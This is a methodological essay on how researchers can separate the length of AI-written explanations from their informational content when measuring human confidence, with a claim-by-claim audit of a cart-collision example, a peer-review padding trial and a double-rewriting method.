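# Separating Length from Informational Content in Studies of AI Explanations

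## Why a longer explanation is hard to interpret

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, usually give an answer along with text that argues for it, which researchers call an explanation. Studies of these explanations measure their effect on human confidence, the probability a reader assigns to the AI's answer being correct. They often also measure reliance, which is whether the reader accepts the answer or acts on it. People tend to believe an answer more when its explanation is longer, and this change in confidence or reliance is called the length effect. But longer explanations usually also contain more information, so the effect could come from the number of words or from the information.

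*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used a physics question that illustrates the problem. A moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Which quantity is the same for both carts immediately afterwards: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? The answer is velocity. Suppose an AI gives that answer twice. The first time, it adds 30 words saying that collisions conserve velocity, so the carts end up with the same velocity. The second time, it adds 110 words to define velocity, point out that carts stuck together must move together, and note that their different masses rule out equal momentum and equal kinetic energy. A reader gives the first answer a 60% chance of being right and the second 75%.

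This reader may have responded to differences in content rather than to length. The short explanation contains a mistake (collisions conserve total momentum, not velocity), and only the long one includes an argument against the rival options. The example is modeled on explanations that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote for Steyvers and colleagues. The short versions had a median length of 34 words, and the long versions 115.

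This difficulty is called confounding. Two possible causes vary together, so a comparison cannot show which of them produced the effect. The usual remedy is to randomise which readers get the long text, so that the two groups will, on average, know the same amount of physics and be equally inclined to trust computers. Steyvers and colleagues did something close to this. They gave each participant 40 questions and rotated the explanation styles so that every question appeared about equally often in each style.

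Randomising deals with differences between readers and between questions, but it can't separate the features of a text, because each reader is assigned a whole text. A reader assigned to "long" gets more words, an extra argument and one fewer false statement. The experiment gives a sound estimate of the effect of replacing one text with the other, but attributing that effect to length is an interpretation. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, since a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same combined effect. Instructing the AI to produce the two versions doesn't help much either. Steyvers and colleagues got their short explanations by telling the model to use as few words as possible, and a model under that instruction drops claims along with words.

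### Words, supporting content and diagnostic content

At least three things could have influenced the reader in the cart example. One is length itself. Suppose the long version had opened with "The question asks which quantity is the same for both carts, so we need to find the quantity that is the same for both." This sentence is padding, because it adds over twenty words but no new claim. A reader who trusts the answer more because of it is using length as a cue, relying on a surface feature instead of weighing what the text says.

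Another is supporting content, meaning claims in favor of the given answer, whether or not that answer is right. "Velocity has both a size and a direction" sounds like a reason to pick velocity. But it is easy to make such claims for wrong answers too. If the model had picked linear momentum, it could have written that collisions conserve momentum. That is true of the total and sounds like a strong reason, but it doesn't show that each cart has the same momentum. Many experiments use a procedure that makes such explanations likely. Steyvers and colleagues first took the model's most probable answer and then prompted the model again to explain it. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the multiple-choice questions they selected, so nearly half of its explanations supported a wrong answer.

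Diagnostic content is information that changes the odds that the answer is correct, because it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the reverse. The remark that different masses rule out equal momentum and equal kinetic energy is plausibly diagnostic, because it would be hard to write an equally sound elimination of the alternatives for a wrong answer. It is also supporting content, since it supports velocity as the answer. Diagnostic content can also lower the odds that an answer is correct, as a visible arithmetic error usually does. A single case can't show whether content is diagnostic, because that depends on how often it appears with right and wrong answers across many cases. For example, the short explanation above makes a false claim about physics but still accompanies the right answer.

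The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the share of right answers that come with a given feature, divided by the share of wrong answers that come with it. To update a probability, turn it into odds, multiply by the ratio and turn it back:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with the feature ÷ share of wrong answers with the feature)

A reader who gives an answer a 0.60 probability of being right has odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. A sentence that is equally common with right and wrong answers has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds at 1.5 and the probability at 0.60, however persuasive it sounds. A sentence twice as common with right answers as with wrong ones has a ratio of 2, so the odds become 3 and the probability 0.75. The reader of the two cart explanations moved by this much, from 60% to 75%. Whether the move was justified depends on whether the extra text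 contained something with a ratio of about 2, and the two confidence ratings alone are not enough to determine that.

### When length is itself evidence

The same arithmetic applies to length. Suppose 50% of an AI's right answers come with long explanations, but only 40% of its wrong ones do. A long explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, so a reader who starts with a 0.60 probability that the answer is right should move to about 0.65 before reading any of the explanation. A short explanation has a ratio of 50 to 60, or about 0.83, and should lower the probability to about 0.56. The resulting gap of nearly ten percentage points between long and short explanations is good inference from a weak signal. A length effect is therefore not necessarily an error, even if it comes entirely from the number of words. A researcher has to know how length and correctness are related in the texts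 readers normally see before calling it one.

Quite a few recent papers have compared the lengths of right and wrong answers, mostly for other purposes, and their results conflict. They more often find that a given model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on a set of mathematics problems, two models averaged more than 6,000 tokens (word fragments) when wrong and fewer than 3,000 when right. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the same tendency in nearly every model tested, even at lengths well below the permitted maximum, so answers cut off mid-reasoning can't fully explain it.

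Question difficulty could explain a link between long reasoning and mistakes, since hard questions lead to more of both. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for difficulty by sampling 16 reasoning texts per question from each of ten models and comparing only texts for the same question. Shorter texts were still more often correct for most models, especially on harder mathematics. This pattern may be limited to models trained to reason at length before answering. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds it in such models but finds no stable link between length and correctness in general-purpose ones.

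Uncertainty is another likely reason for a longer explanation. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that four models were less certain when their responses ran longer, and that an unsure model tended to begin with safe, uninformative words, for instance by repeating the question. If that holds more widely, padding can carry information even though it makes no claim, because it can be evidence against the answer. Among very short factual answers, wrong ones also tend to be longer, as *The First Token Knows* (2026) notes, and in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which used two small models, measures based only on answer length rivalled elaborate methods of detecting false answers.

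There are exceptions, including models whose correct answers are longer. Son, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *KAIO*, compared the lengths of right and wrong answers for each of 17 models on 44 hard Korean mathematics problems and found no detectable difference for most of them. With only 44 problems, this is weak evidence that there is no difference. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when right and 5,532 when wrong, and Qwen3-32B showed an even stronger difference in the same direction. Other comparisons use even smaller samples. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* reports that DeepSeek R1's reasoning on 100 medical questions was more than twice as long when its answer was wrong, and proposes short reasoning as a practical sign of accuracy, but only seven of the answers were wrong.

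Much of this evidence concerns reasoning text produced before the answer, which readers often don't see. The link looks weaker in the finished responses people read. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* finds no correlation (0.02) between word count and expert-rated accuracy across three chatbots. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* finds a correlation of −0.22 between word count and adherence to medical guidelines when it pools four models, but the correlation was −0.60 for Qwen and near zero for DeepSeek and Claude. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) pools the responses of 34 models to 169 radiology questions. Correct responses had a median of 280 tokens and incorrect ones 256, and a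 random correct response would be longer than a random incorrect one only about 52% of the time. Even this small difference disappeared when the models also received a report of retrieved evidence.

Comparisons between models can give a different result. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 legal research questions, and models with longer average answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Drozdov and colleagues attribute this to capability rather than verbosity. GPT-5.5 ranked second in accuracy even though its answers, at about 990 words, were among the shortest. The reference answers, written by attorneys, averaged 536 words. A reading of the public answers suggested that the extra length was mostly headings, background and steps that nobody would dispute.

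Comparing answers within one model and comparing them across models can give opposite results, and both can be correct. Within one model, length can rise with difficulty and doubt. Across models, it can rise with skill, or just because the developer of the best model at the time happens to favor longer answers. In a hypothetical example, Model A is right 80% of the time and averages 195 words when right and 220 when wrong, while Model B is right 50% of the time and averages 95 words when right and 105 when wrong. Each model's wrong answers are longer, but in a pool with equal numbers of answers from both models, the right answers average about 157 words and the wrong ones about 138. Someone who always uses Model A should therefore treat a long answer as a mild warning, while someone who doesn't know which model wrote the answer should treat its length as mildly reassuring.

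The grading method matters too. Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, had surgeons rate answers about hip replacement. The system with the longest answers got the highest accuracy rating, and the one with the shortest got the lowest. They warn that length itself may have raised the surgeons' ratings of comprehensiveness. It could also have raised the accuracy ratings, in which case those ratings would not be an independent standard for testing the effect of length. Checklists have a related weakness, because a longer text has more chances to satisfy each item. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models scored higher on a rubric when the prompt asked for more detail. An answer key that fixes the right answer in advance avoids both problems.

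Studies of explanations need a measure of how often long and short explanations accompany right and wrong answers when the model has already chosen its answer before explaining it. None of these papers quite provides one. Researchers can count this in a sample of explanations written without any instruction about length, and the result seems worth reporting. The count will not describe the experiment itself, though. If every question appears equally often with a long and a short explanation, length has a likelihood ratio of 1 by design. Readers don't know this, so they may rely on a habit that works tolerably well elsewhere but is scored as a mistake in the experiment.

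### Three causal questions

"Does length increase confidence?" can mean at least three things, and researchers should decide which one they mean before anyone writes the texts.

A researcher can study the effect of longer text as a model naturally writes it, including any extra claims it adds. A company needs this information to choose a default length for its assistant's explanations. Confounding length with content does no harm for that purpose, because users will get both together. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) takes this approach, comparing how often people agree with correct responses and reject incorrect ones when the responses are short, medium or long. People did better with medium-length responses than with short ones, and long responses brought no comparable benefit. Steyvers and colleagues also studied length this way and found that longer explanations raised confidence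 without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Either padding or supporting content could have produced that result.

Whether readers use length as a cue is a different question. Testing it requires two texts that make the same claims at different lengths.

To predict what more content does when the length stays the same, a researcher has to specify the kind of content. Extra supporting content should raise readers' confidence in both right and wrong answers. Extra diagnostic content, if readers can use it, should raise their confidence in right answers and lower it, or at least raise it less, for wrong ones.

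The separate effects of length and content may not add up to the effect of a naturally longer explanation, because the two can interact. Padding may hide the one sentence that would have revealed a wrong answer, or a dense paragraph may contain more than a hurried reader takes in. A study that varies only length or only content at a time will miss these interactions.

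## Deciding and checking what counts as the same content

To show that extra words raised a reader's confidence, researchers must first show that the longer and shorter explanations had the same content. "The same" can mean at least three things, each suited to a different causal question.

The strictest standard requires both versions to make the same claims, either explicitly or by clear implication. A study of length as a cue needs this standard because, when the claims match, only the number of words and the way they are arranged can explain a difference in confidence.

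A looser standard requires only that the versions give the answer the same support. They may make different claims, as long as a careful reader would find the reasons to accept the answer equally good in both, and likewise for the reasons to doubt it. This standard suits a study of whether longer explanations persuade people more than their arguments justify. It also allows more natural texts, since a long version that can't add any claims tends to read oddly.

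The loosest definition is same diagnostic value, which requires only that the content of both versions change the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. It suits studies of whether extra confidence is justified. Suppose both versions have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a reader who starts at 0.60 should end near 0.69 with either one. If readers of the short version average 0.70 and readers of the long version 0.78, the eight-point gap is unjustified, but either the extra words or the supporting content could have caused it.

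Texts that make the same claims should also meet the two looser standards, apart from any information that length itself provides about correctness. Meeting one of the looser standards doesn't guarantee meeting the other, because supporting content isn't always diagnostic. A study of the effects of naturally longer explanations doesn't need to meet any of the three standards.

Work on texts as experimental treatments, such as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), draws a similar line between a whole text and the features inside it. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, separate the effect of giving a document a different label from the effect of changing one property while its other relevant attributes stay fixed. If Z stands for a set of claims, the effect of words alone is:

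average over Z of (confidence after a long text with claims Z − confidence after a short text with claims Z)

Separating length from content requires both a long and a short text for every set of claims, Z, a condition that statisticians call overlap. Natural explanations rarely meet this condition, and *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) reports significant bias in naive estimates that ignore the problem. Researchers therefore have to write the missing texts themselves and then check that the claims match.

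### From two texts to a verdict

Researchers should first choose a unit of length, before they write anything. Words are the usual choice because everyone understands them, but it is unclear how to count a formula, and some languages, such as Chinese, don't put spaces between words. Characters avoid that problem and reflect how much of the screen a text fills, but replacing short words with long ones raises the count without adding any words. Tokens matter for a model's limits and costs, but models divide text into tokens differently and readers don't see them. Reading time best reflects the effort a text demands, but it is partly a result of the experiment, since a reader who starts to doubt an answer may slow down. Comparing only readers who took equally long could therefore bias the result.

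For English texts, words seem the best default unit of length, with characters and measured reading time reported alongside. Studies need to state the unit, because even work on brevity can be unclear about it. For example, *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) describes part of its conciseness score as a count of removed tokens in one place and of removed words in another. Repetition is also worth reporting. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses an effective length, which is the total length times the share of the text that isn't repetition, so padding a text by repeating it increases the total but not the effective length.

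Next, someone splits each text into single claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires that each claim be indivisible, keep enough of the original to avoid ambiguity, be verifiable, and make sense without its context. The list lets a critic point to the exact claim that one version lacks. But people can still disagree about what counts as a single claim. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, ask how many facts are in the statement that a dog was brown and very tall. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, concede that a practical definition may be impossible.

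Claim counts depend heavily on who or what does the splitting. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied six splitting methods to the same AI-written biographies. The average number of claims that the original text supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. Zhang and colleagues got 17 units per news summary, compared with 11 under an earlier scheme. A count therefore means little without its splitting rules, and counts from different studies aren't comparable.

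Written rules help in counting claims. *Satyrn* (2024) publishes rules that count one claim per list item and none for transitions. They also count each level of detail in a date separately, whereas none of the methods Wanner and colleagues examined split the date of Alfred Hitchcock's death into month, day and year. Either way of counting dates works if the same person applies it to both versions without knowing which one the study treats as long.

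Agreement between people varies just as widely. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, 2026) reports 92% agreement, not corrected for chance, between two trained annotators who split statements from health videos. The project took about 400 hours for 1,191 claims, or about 20 minutes per claim, including the time spent labeling each claim in several ways. In *ClaimPT* (2026), annotators of Portuguese news agreed much less, with an overlap score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.54, even for material that both had marked. Schmidt and colleagues found large differences in how finely people and models split texts despite detailed guidelines, but only three of their documents had two human annotators. Explanations of an answer are probably closer to the health videos than to news, since nearly every sentence asserts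 something, but none of these studies tested them.

A language model can split explanations into units more cheaply than people can. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted, and found that one claim misstated the source and 13 made no sense on their own. These counts don't show whether the model split the text finely enough. People may still do better on short texts, and most explanations are short. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) reports that raters found human-written and model-written units about equally good, but that the human-written ones worked better for evaluating shorter texts.

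Once the claims are listed, deciding whether each one appears in the other version is fairly reliable. Liu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75 for this task, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and Zhang and colleagues report 0.74. Both teams took claims from a reference text and looked for them in another text. This misses anything the other text adds, so an audit has to check in both directions.

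Partial matches are a common problem. Zhang and colleagues broke statements into smaller parts, such as who did something and to what. In 21% of cases, only some of a verb's parts appeared in the other text. Letting annotators say when they are unsure also helps. *VeriTrail* (2025) had people label claims against source articles, and agreement (alpha) was 0.68 where nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 where at least one person did. Researchers should rewrite doubtful passages rather than settle them by majority vote.

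An entailment check then tests whether everything in the long version follows from the short one, and the reverse. It can catch changes that lists miss, such as a "because" that has become an "and". But people find these judgments harder. In *Open Information Extraction on Scientific Text* (2018), at least five people judged whether a short extracted statement followed from a sentence. They agreed 76% of the time, but alpha was only 0.44. Background knowledge is part of the difficulty. A physicist can derive a whole explanation from the question alone, and then every correct version "follows" from every other. Judges need a rule that limits them to the text, the question and ordinary vocabulary.

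Models can run this check as well. Ghafari and colleagues prompt a model to judge, yes or no, whether a shortened answer keeps the core meaning and all named entities, such as dates and places. They compared their final conciseness scores with human ratings, but did not do the same for these yes-or-no judgments. Keeping the "core meaning" is also a weak test of whether two explanations have the same content, since they can share a conclusion but give different reasons for it.

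Finally, judges say whether either version gives more reason to accept the answer, and separately whether either gives more reason to doubt it. They shouldn't know the hypothesis or whether the answer is right. This step detects differences in emphasis and tone that claim lists leave out, and it is the only direct test of whether both versions give the answer the same support. The closest evidence on its reliability comes from *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), where annotators agreed 88.5% of the time on whether a claim supported or attacked an essay's position. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.623. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement.

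Length can also bias judges. When Liu and colleagues asked annotators which summaries they preferred without showing them the source article, the annotators' preferences correlated strongly with summary length. One remedy is to have judges compare the claim lists, with repeated claims listed once, before they read the prose. Judges may also report "no difference" because they weren't paying attention. Researchers can test for this by including some pairs in which they have removed an important claim from one explanation. If judges miss these omissions, their other verdicts are unreliable.

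A low automatic similarity score is a useful reason to inspect a pair first, but such scores can't replace this procedure. They typically turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the two lists are. The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which version has the extra claim. It may also stay high when a single "not" reverses a claim, because almost every word is unchanged. Schmidt and colleagues had to use human decisions to tune the cutoff for a match, so the score still relied on people. Scores based on shared wording can also be lower for texts that cover more of the content. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4's summaries covered slightly more of the reference content than those of BART, an older model (0.55 against 0.51), but scored lower on shared two-word sequences (0.13 against 0.20). No comparison of two texts can reveal diagnostic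 value.

### An audit of the cart explanations

The texts behind the cart example show how the procedure works. Steyvers and colleagues published GPT-3.5's explanations for that question, including a short and a long one that both begin by saying the model is sure. The short one has 32 words and the long one 138, or about 4.3 times as many. Counting each assertion once gives this inventory:

| Claim | Short | Long | True? |
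|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is A, velocity | Yes | Yes, twice | Yes |
| The writer is sure | Yes | Yes | Can't be checked |
| Velocity is a vector quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The carts have the same final velocity | Yes | Yes, twice | Yes |
| Collisions conserve velocity | Yes | No | No |
| Velocity describes speed and direction | No | Yes | Yes |
| The carts stick together | No | Yes | Yes, stated in the question |
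| A closed system's total momentum is constant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the carts are involved in the collision | No | Yes | Yes, as an idealisation |
| The carts' total momentum is the same before and after | No | Yes | Yes |
| The carts have different masses | No | Yes | Yes, stated in the question |
| Their kinetic energies differ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Their momenta differ | No | Yes | Yes |

The short text makes five claims and the long one makes twelve, with four in common. Another annotator might count only ten in the long text by merging the two claims about what velocity is and the two about kinetic energy and momentum. The direction of matching matters more than these merges, because an annotator who only looked for the short text's claims in the long one would find four of the five and might conclude that the texts are nearly equivalent. Looking only for the long text's claims in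 the short one would miss the short text's false claim about conserved velocity.

One of the four claims counted as shared is doubtful because its wording in the short text is ambiguous. The text ends with "the final velocity of the two carts will be the same", which follows a remark about conservation and could mean the same as each other or the same as before the collision. The second reading is false, because the moving cart slows to three quarters of its original speed. The table uses the first, more charitable reading.

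Neither text entails the other. The short text doesn't imply that the kinetic energies differ, and the long text doesn't imply that collisions conserve velocity.

The reasoning also differs. The short text derives the shared velocity from a law that doesn't exist. The long text correctly says that the carts move together because they stick, but then wrongly credits conservation of momentum, which only determines how fast the joined carts move. If the carts bounced apart without losing energy, momentum would still be conserved, but the heavy cart would leave at half its original speed and the light one at one and a half times that original speed.

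The long text's remark about masses also rules out every other option. The remark assumes the shared velocity, so it isn't independent proof, but blind judges who know some physics would very likely find more reason to accept the answer in the long version. The pair therefore fails the same-support standard as well as the same-claims standard.

To compare the features' diagnostic value, a researcher would have to count how often each one accompanies right and wrong answers. The GPT-3.5 set had 350 questions, about 192 of them answered correctly. If the explanations soundly ruled out the rival answers in 30% of the right cases and 15% of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio would be 2, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, so even the full set would give only a rough estimate for one feature.

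A matched pair is possible here. This version keeps all 12 claims of the long text, and its mistaken reason, in 59 words:

> I am sure the answer is [A], velocity, a vector quantity describing speed and direction. The carts stick together, so they share a final velocity. This follows from conservation of momentum: a closed system's total momentum is constant, and only the carts are involved, so theirs is unchanged. Their masses differ, so their kinetic energies and momenta differ too.

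Comparing it with the 138-word original would come much closer to testing the effect of words alone. Correcting the physics in only one version would make their content differ.

### Content depends on the reader

A sentence can be padding for an expert but informative for a novice. The table counts "velocity describes speed and direction" as a claim, but a physics teacher learns nothing from it. A reader who thinks velocity is just another word for speed does learn something, and may need it to follow the rest of the explanation. Ghafari and colleagues note a similar problem across subjects, since explanatory detail in education or a regulatory disclosure in finance can look redundant but still be essential.

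The same-claims standard requires a definition to appear in both versions or in neither, regardless of what readers know. The other two standards depend on readers' knowledge, so judges should know about as much as the participants. A short quiz beforehand can show which participants already know the added facts. If the long version raises confidence only among those who don't, the added content is a more likely cause than length.

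Suppose the long version adds the example of two skaters who grab hold of each other and glide off at the same velocity. This is a new claim, so it breaks the strict standard. It offers little extra proof to someone who understands the principle, but others may be able to check it against their own experience. Researchers testing length as a cue should leave such examples out, while those using same support can let the judges decide whether they add support.

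A restatement is harder to classify because it can pass every check and still help readers understand. Someone who missed the point about sticking together the first time may get it the second time. The extra words then raise confidence by getting a claim across rather than by acting as a length cue. Asking participants afterwards which claims the explanation made can help distinguish these two effects. If readers of the long version remember more claims, better understanding could plausibly explain their higher confidence.

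Hedges need their own column in the inventory. "The carts share a velocity" and "the carts probably share a velocity" are about the same fact but give different amounts of support. If the model hedges more often when it is wrong, a hedge is also evidence of an error. Nilizadeh and colleagues record certainty separately from the claim, and their annotators agreed on it 92.9% of the time. Other content can change along with a hedge, as it did in the cart texts. When the prompt asked for a very short explanation of why the model was not sure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might have different velocities and ended by naming D, linear momentum, as the correct answer.

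## Adding words without adding substance

The most direct way to test whether length acts as a cue is to pad an explanation. Researchers take one text, write a longer version that makes no new claims, and randomly assign each reader one of the two. If the padding adds no information, any difference in average confidence between the two groups comes from the extra words.

Researchers should compare the two versions within each question, subtracting the short version's average confidence from the padded version's, and then average these differences across questions. Otherwise, an easy question that happened to get more readers for its padded version would make padding look persuasive. No reader should see both versions of an explanation, because that would reveal the study's purpose. The study also needs quite a few source texts, since the padding of any single one might be unusually clumsy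 or smooth.

### A trial with peer reviews

The clearest example of this design used peer reviews written by people rather than AI explanations. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, that tested whether padding a review makes it look better. An earlier analysis of another conference had found a weak link between a review's length and how helpful authors thought it was, but the longer reviews may have been more helpful.

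The researchers chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and lengthened it by hand. They repeated the summary in other places, restated headings in the opening sentences of sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings as prose, and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

Each of the 458 evaluators received a paper and judged one version of one review of it. Of these, 334 had reviewed other papers for the conference and 124 had overseen reviewers. None had handled the paper they were given, so they had not seen the original review. They knew they were taking part in research on review quality, but not that the trial concerned length.

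The padded reviews got an average overall score of 4.29 on a 7-point scale, against 3.73 for the originals. The ratings on four narrower questions, each on a 5-point scale, rose as well:

| Rating | Rise in average score | Probability that the long version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Coverage of required aspects | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Constructive feedback | 0.37 | 0.60 |
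| Support for its judgments | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The last column gives the probability that a random evaluator of the long version scored it higher than a random evaluator of the short version of the same review, counting a tie as half. If padding had no effect, this would be 0.5. For overall quality, it is 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69). If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, that would correspond to a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for text meant to add no information.

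The interval is too narrow for a claim about reviews in general. Goldberg and colleagues computed it by resampling the evaluators within each review, but they kept the same ten reviews. It therefore describes how precisely they measured the effect for these ten texts. Ten other reviews, or padding written by someone else, could give a different result.

Having each evaluator judge only one review also adds noise, since some people are stricter than others. Goldberg and colleagues' estimates from a larger set of ratings at the same conference imply that differences in strictness account for about 23% of the variance in the scores outside evaluators give the same review. A study in which every reader judges many items, half of them padded, can remove this part of the noise. But readers who see both styles are more likely to notice the padding, so researchers should ask them at the end what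 they thought the study was about.

### What the padded reviews contained

Goldberg and colleagues describe the added text as non-informative. Their preprint, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), reports the same trial results as the journal version and prints two of the ten reviews in both short and long versions. The two examples only partly support that description.

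The main difficulty is that paraphrasing a paper's abstract can add new claims to a review. One of the printed reviews concerns a method for training models that still perform well when their data change. The original sums up the paper in three sentences. The padded version adds a long paraphrase of the abstract, including claims missing from the original, such as that most older methods of this kind perform poorly and that some of them are special cases of the new one. The pair therefore fails the same-claims standard.

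They describe the paper without judging it, though, and every evaluator had the paper. Evaluators who had read it learned nothing from the paraphrase. Those who had only skimmed it may have followed the criticisms better with the abstract at hand, and could reasonably have rated the review higher. Evaluators may also have taken the paraphrase as a sign that the reviewer understood the paper, although copying an abstract takes no understanding. In the other printed example, the reviewer even calls the paper's method "our approach", a slip left over from the copying.

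The written-out ratings matter most for the coverage score. On the questionnaire, evaluators judged whether the review "adequately comments on Soundness, Presentation, and Contribution". Both versions listed the reviewer's ratings for these at the bottom, but only the padded version also stated them in a sentence. An evaluator who took the instructions literally had some reason to give the padded version a higher score. So the coverage score, which showed the largest effect in the trial, is probably the weakest evidence of a bias.

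The padding also changed the review's tone by adding phrases such as "in my opinion" to plain judgments and filling the paraphrased abstract with distancing words like "claims to". Evaluators were told to consider politeness when rating how constructive the feedback was, so these softeners could have raised that score legitimately. The padding also numbered the criticisms and announced their topics, which may have made the review easier to follow.

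None of this explains away the overall result. The instructions for the overall score emphasise insight and usefulness to authors, and the padded versions of the printed reviews add no criticism or suggestions. The trial is good evidence that experts reward longer text that adds little substance, but weaker evidence that they reward words alone. A follow-up could test this by randomly assigning experts to reviews padded only with filler or only with the abstract.

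Applying the result to AI explanations requires extrapolation. The evaluators rated the quality of a review, not the probability that an answer was correct. The reviews also had no answer key, so the trial can't show whether padding makes people believe mistakes. The original reviews were several times longer than the short explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and doubling or tripling such a short text could have a larger or smaller effect.

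### Lengthening with a language model

Researchers can pad ten reviews by hand, but a study with a hundred explanations will probably use a language model, and whether the control works will then depend on the prompt. Ghafari and colleagues needed wordy answers to test their conciseness score, so they told GPT-4o to add redundancy and "extra explanations" while preserving all facts and adding no new ones. This was fine for their purpose because their three annotators rated only the answers' conciseness. In a study of confidence, the same prompt could undo the control, because extra explanations give readers more reasons to believe the answer.

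The cart example shows the difference. Take the ten-word explanation "The carts stick together, so they share a final velocity." One way to lengthen it is this:

> The question asks which quantity is the same for both carts. To answer it, consider what happens to the carts: they stick together. Since the carts stick together, they share a final velocity. In other words, both carts share the same final velocity.

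Another is this:

> The carts stick together, so they share a final velocity. Objects that are joined have to cover the same distance in the same time and in the same direction, so neither cart can ever pull ahead of the other or fall behind it.

Both versions have 43 words, but the first only restates the question and repeats claims, while the second explains why carts that stick together must share a velocity. A reader can check that reasoning. A model could produce the second version without breaking the ban on new facts, because the original already implies everything in it about these carts.

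Two other sets of lengthening instructions would also fail to isolate the effect of added words. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses 50 pairs in which the longer response adds "detail and elaboration" but is meant to add no facts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a prompt requesting more explanation and context, with only the answer held fixed. Both papers test models that evaluate text, not human readers.

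A safer prompt allows the model only to restate the question, announce what comes next, or reword a claim from a numbered list. The model may not add reasons, examples, definitions, hedges or statements of certainty. Researchers should still compare the claims in every pair of explanations, because models don't reliably follow such rules.

### Rewriting both versions

Even when a model lengthens a text without adding claims, its rewrite can differ from the short original in more than length. The rewrite may also have better grammar, tidier formatting or a blander style, and any of these could change readers' confidence.

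Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a remedy for this while studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human raters. They rewrite each text twice. A short text becomes a long one, and then the model shortens that long one again. The comparison is between the two rewrites, and the original drops out:

one rewrite: long rewrite − original = effect of length + side effects of lengthening

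two rewrites: long rewrite − shortened rewrite = effect of length + side effects of lengthening − side effects of shortening

Suppose readers of an original explanation have an average confidence of 60%, any rewriting adds three percentage points by polishing the prose, and padding adds another four. Average confidence is then 67% among readers of the padded version and 63% among readers of the shortened rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct four-point effect of padding, while comparing the padded version with the original gives seven points, nearly twice the true effect.

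Reber and colleagues tested the method where they could be fairly sure of the true effect. In one test, they added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote each review to change whether it began with a vowel, it also corrected the errors without being asked. One misspelled review scored −7.6 in its original form and −5.6 after each of two rewrites. Single rewriting therefore made the first letter appear to lower the score, while double rewriting correctly gave an effect near zero.

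They also estimated the effect of length on the output of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, which should hardly depend on length. As they made long reviews in the sample increasingly likely to be positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews gave a false length effect that grew. The estimate from single rewriting drifted in the opposite direction, and the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. For several real reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller length effects than the plain comparison. Some of what people call length bias in these models may thus come from other differences between long and short texts.

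The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same on average in both directions, and that they add to the effect of length without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model may elaborate when lengthening a text and cut content when shortening it. If the first rewrite adds an argument and the second removes it, the argument's effect is counted as part of the length effect. If the second rewrite keeps the argument, its effect cancels out because both rewrites contain it, even though the original didn't.

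In one of the printed samples, GPT-4o was told to make a list of the advantages of solid-state drives longer "but change *nothing* else". The original only noted that smaller sizes were available. The longer version elaborated on this point, and when GPT-4o shortened the text again, the result still added that small drives suit compact devices. The reward model scored the three texts at about 0.134, 0.174 and 0.163. For this example, single rewriting would give a length effect of 0.040, and double rewriting 0.010. About three quarters of the apparent effect disappeared because the shortened text kept some of the elaboration or the tidier formatting.

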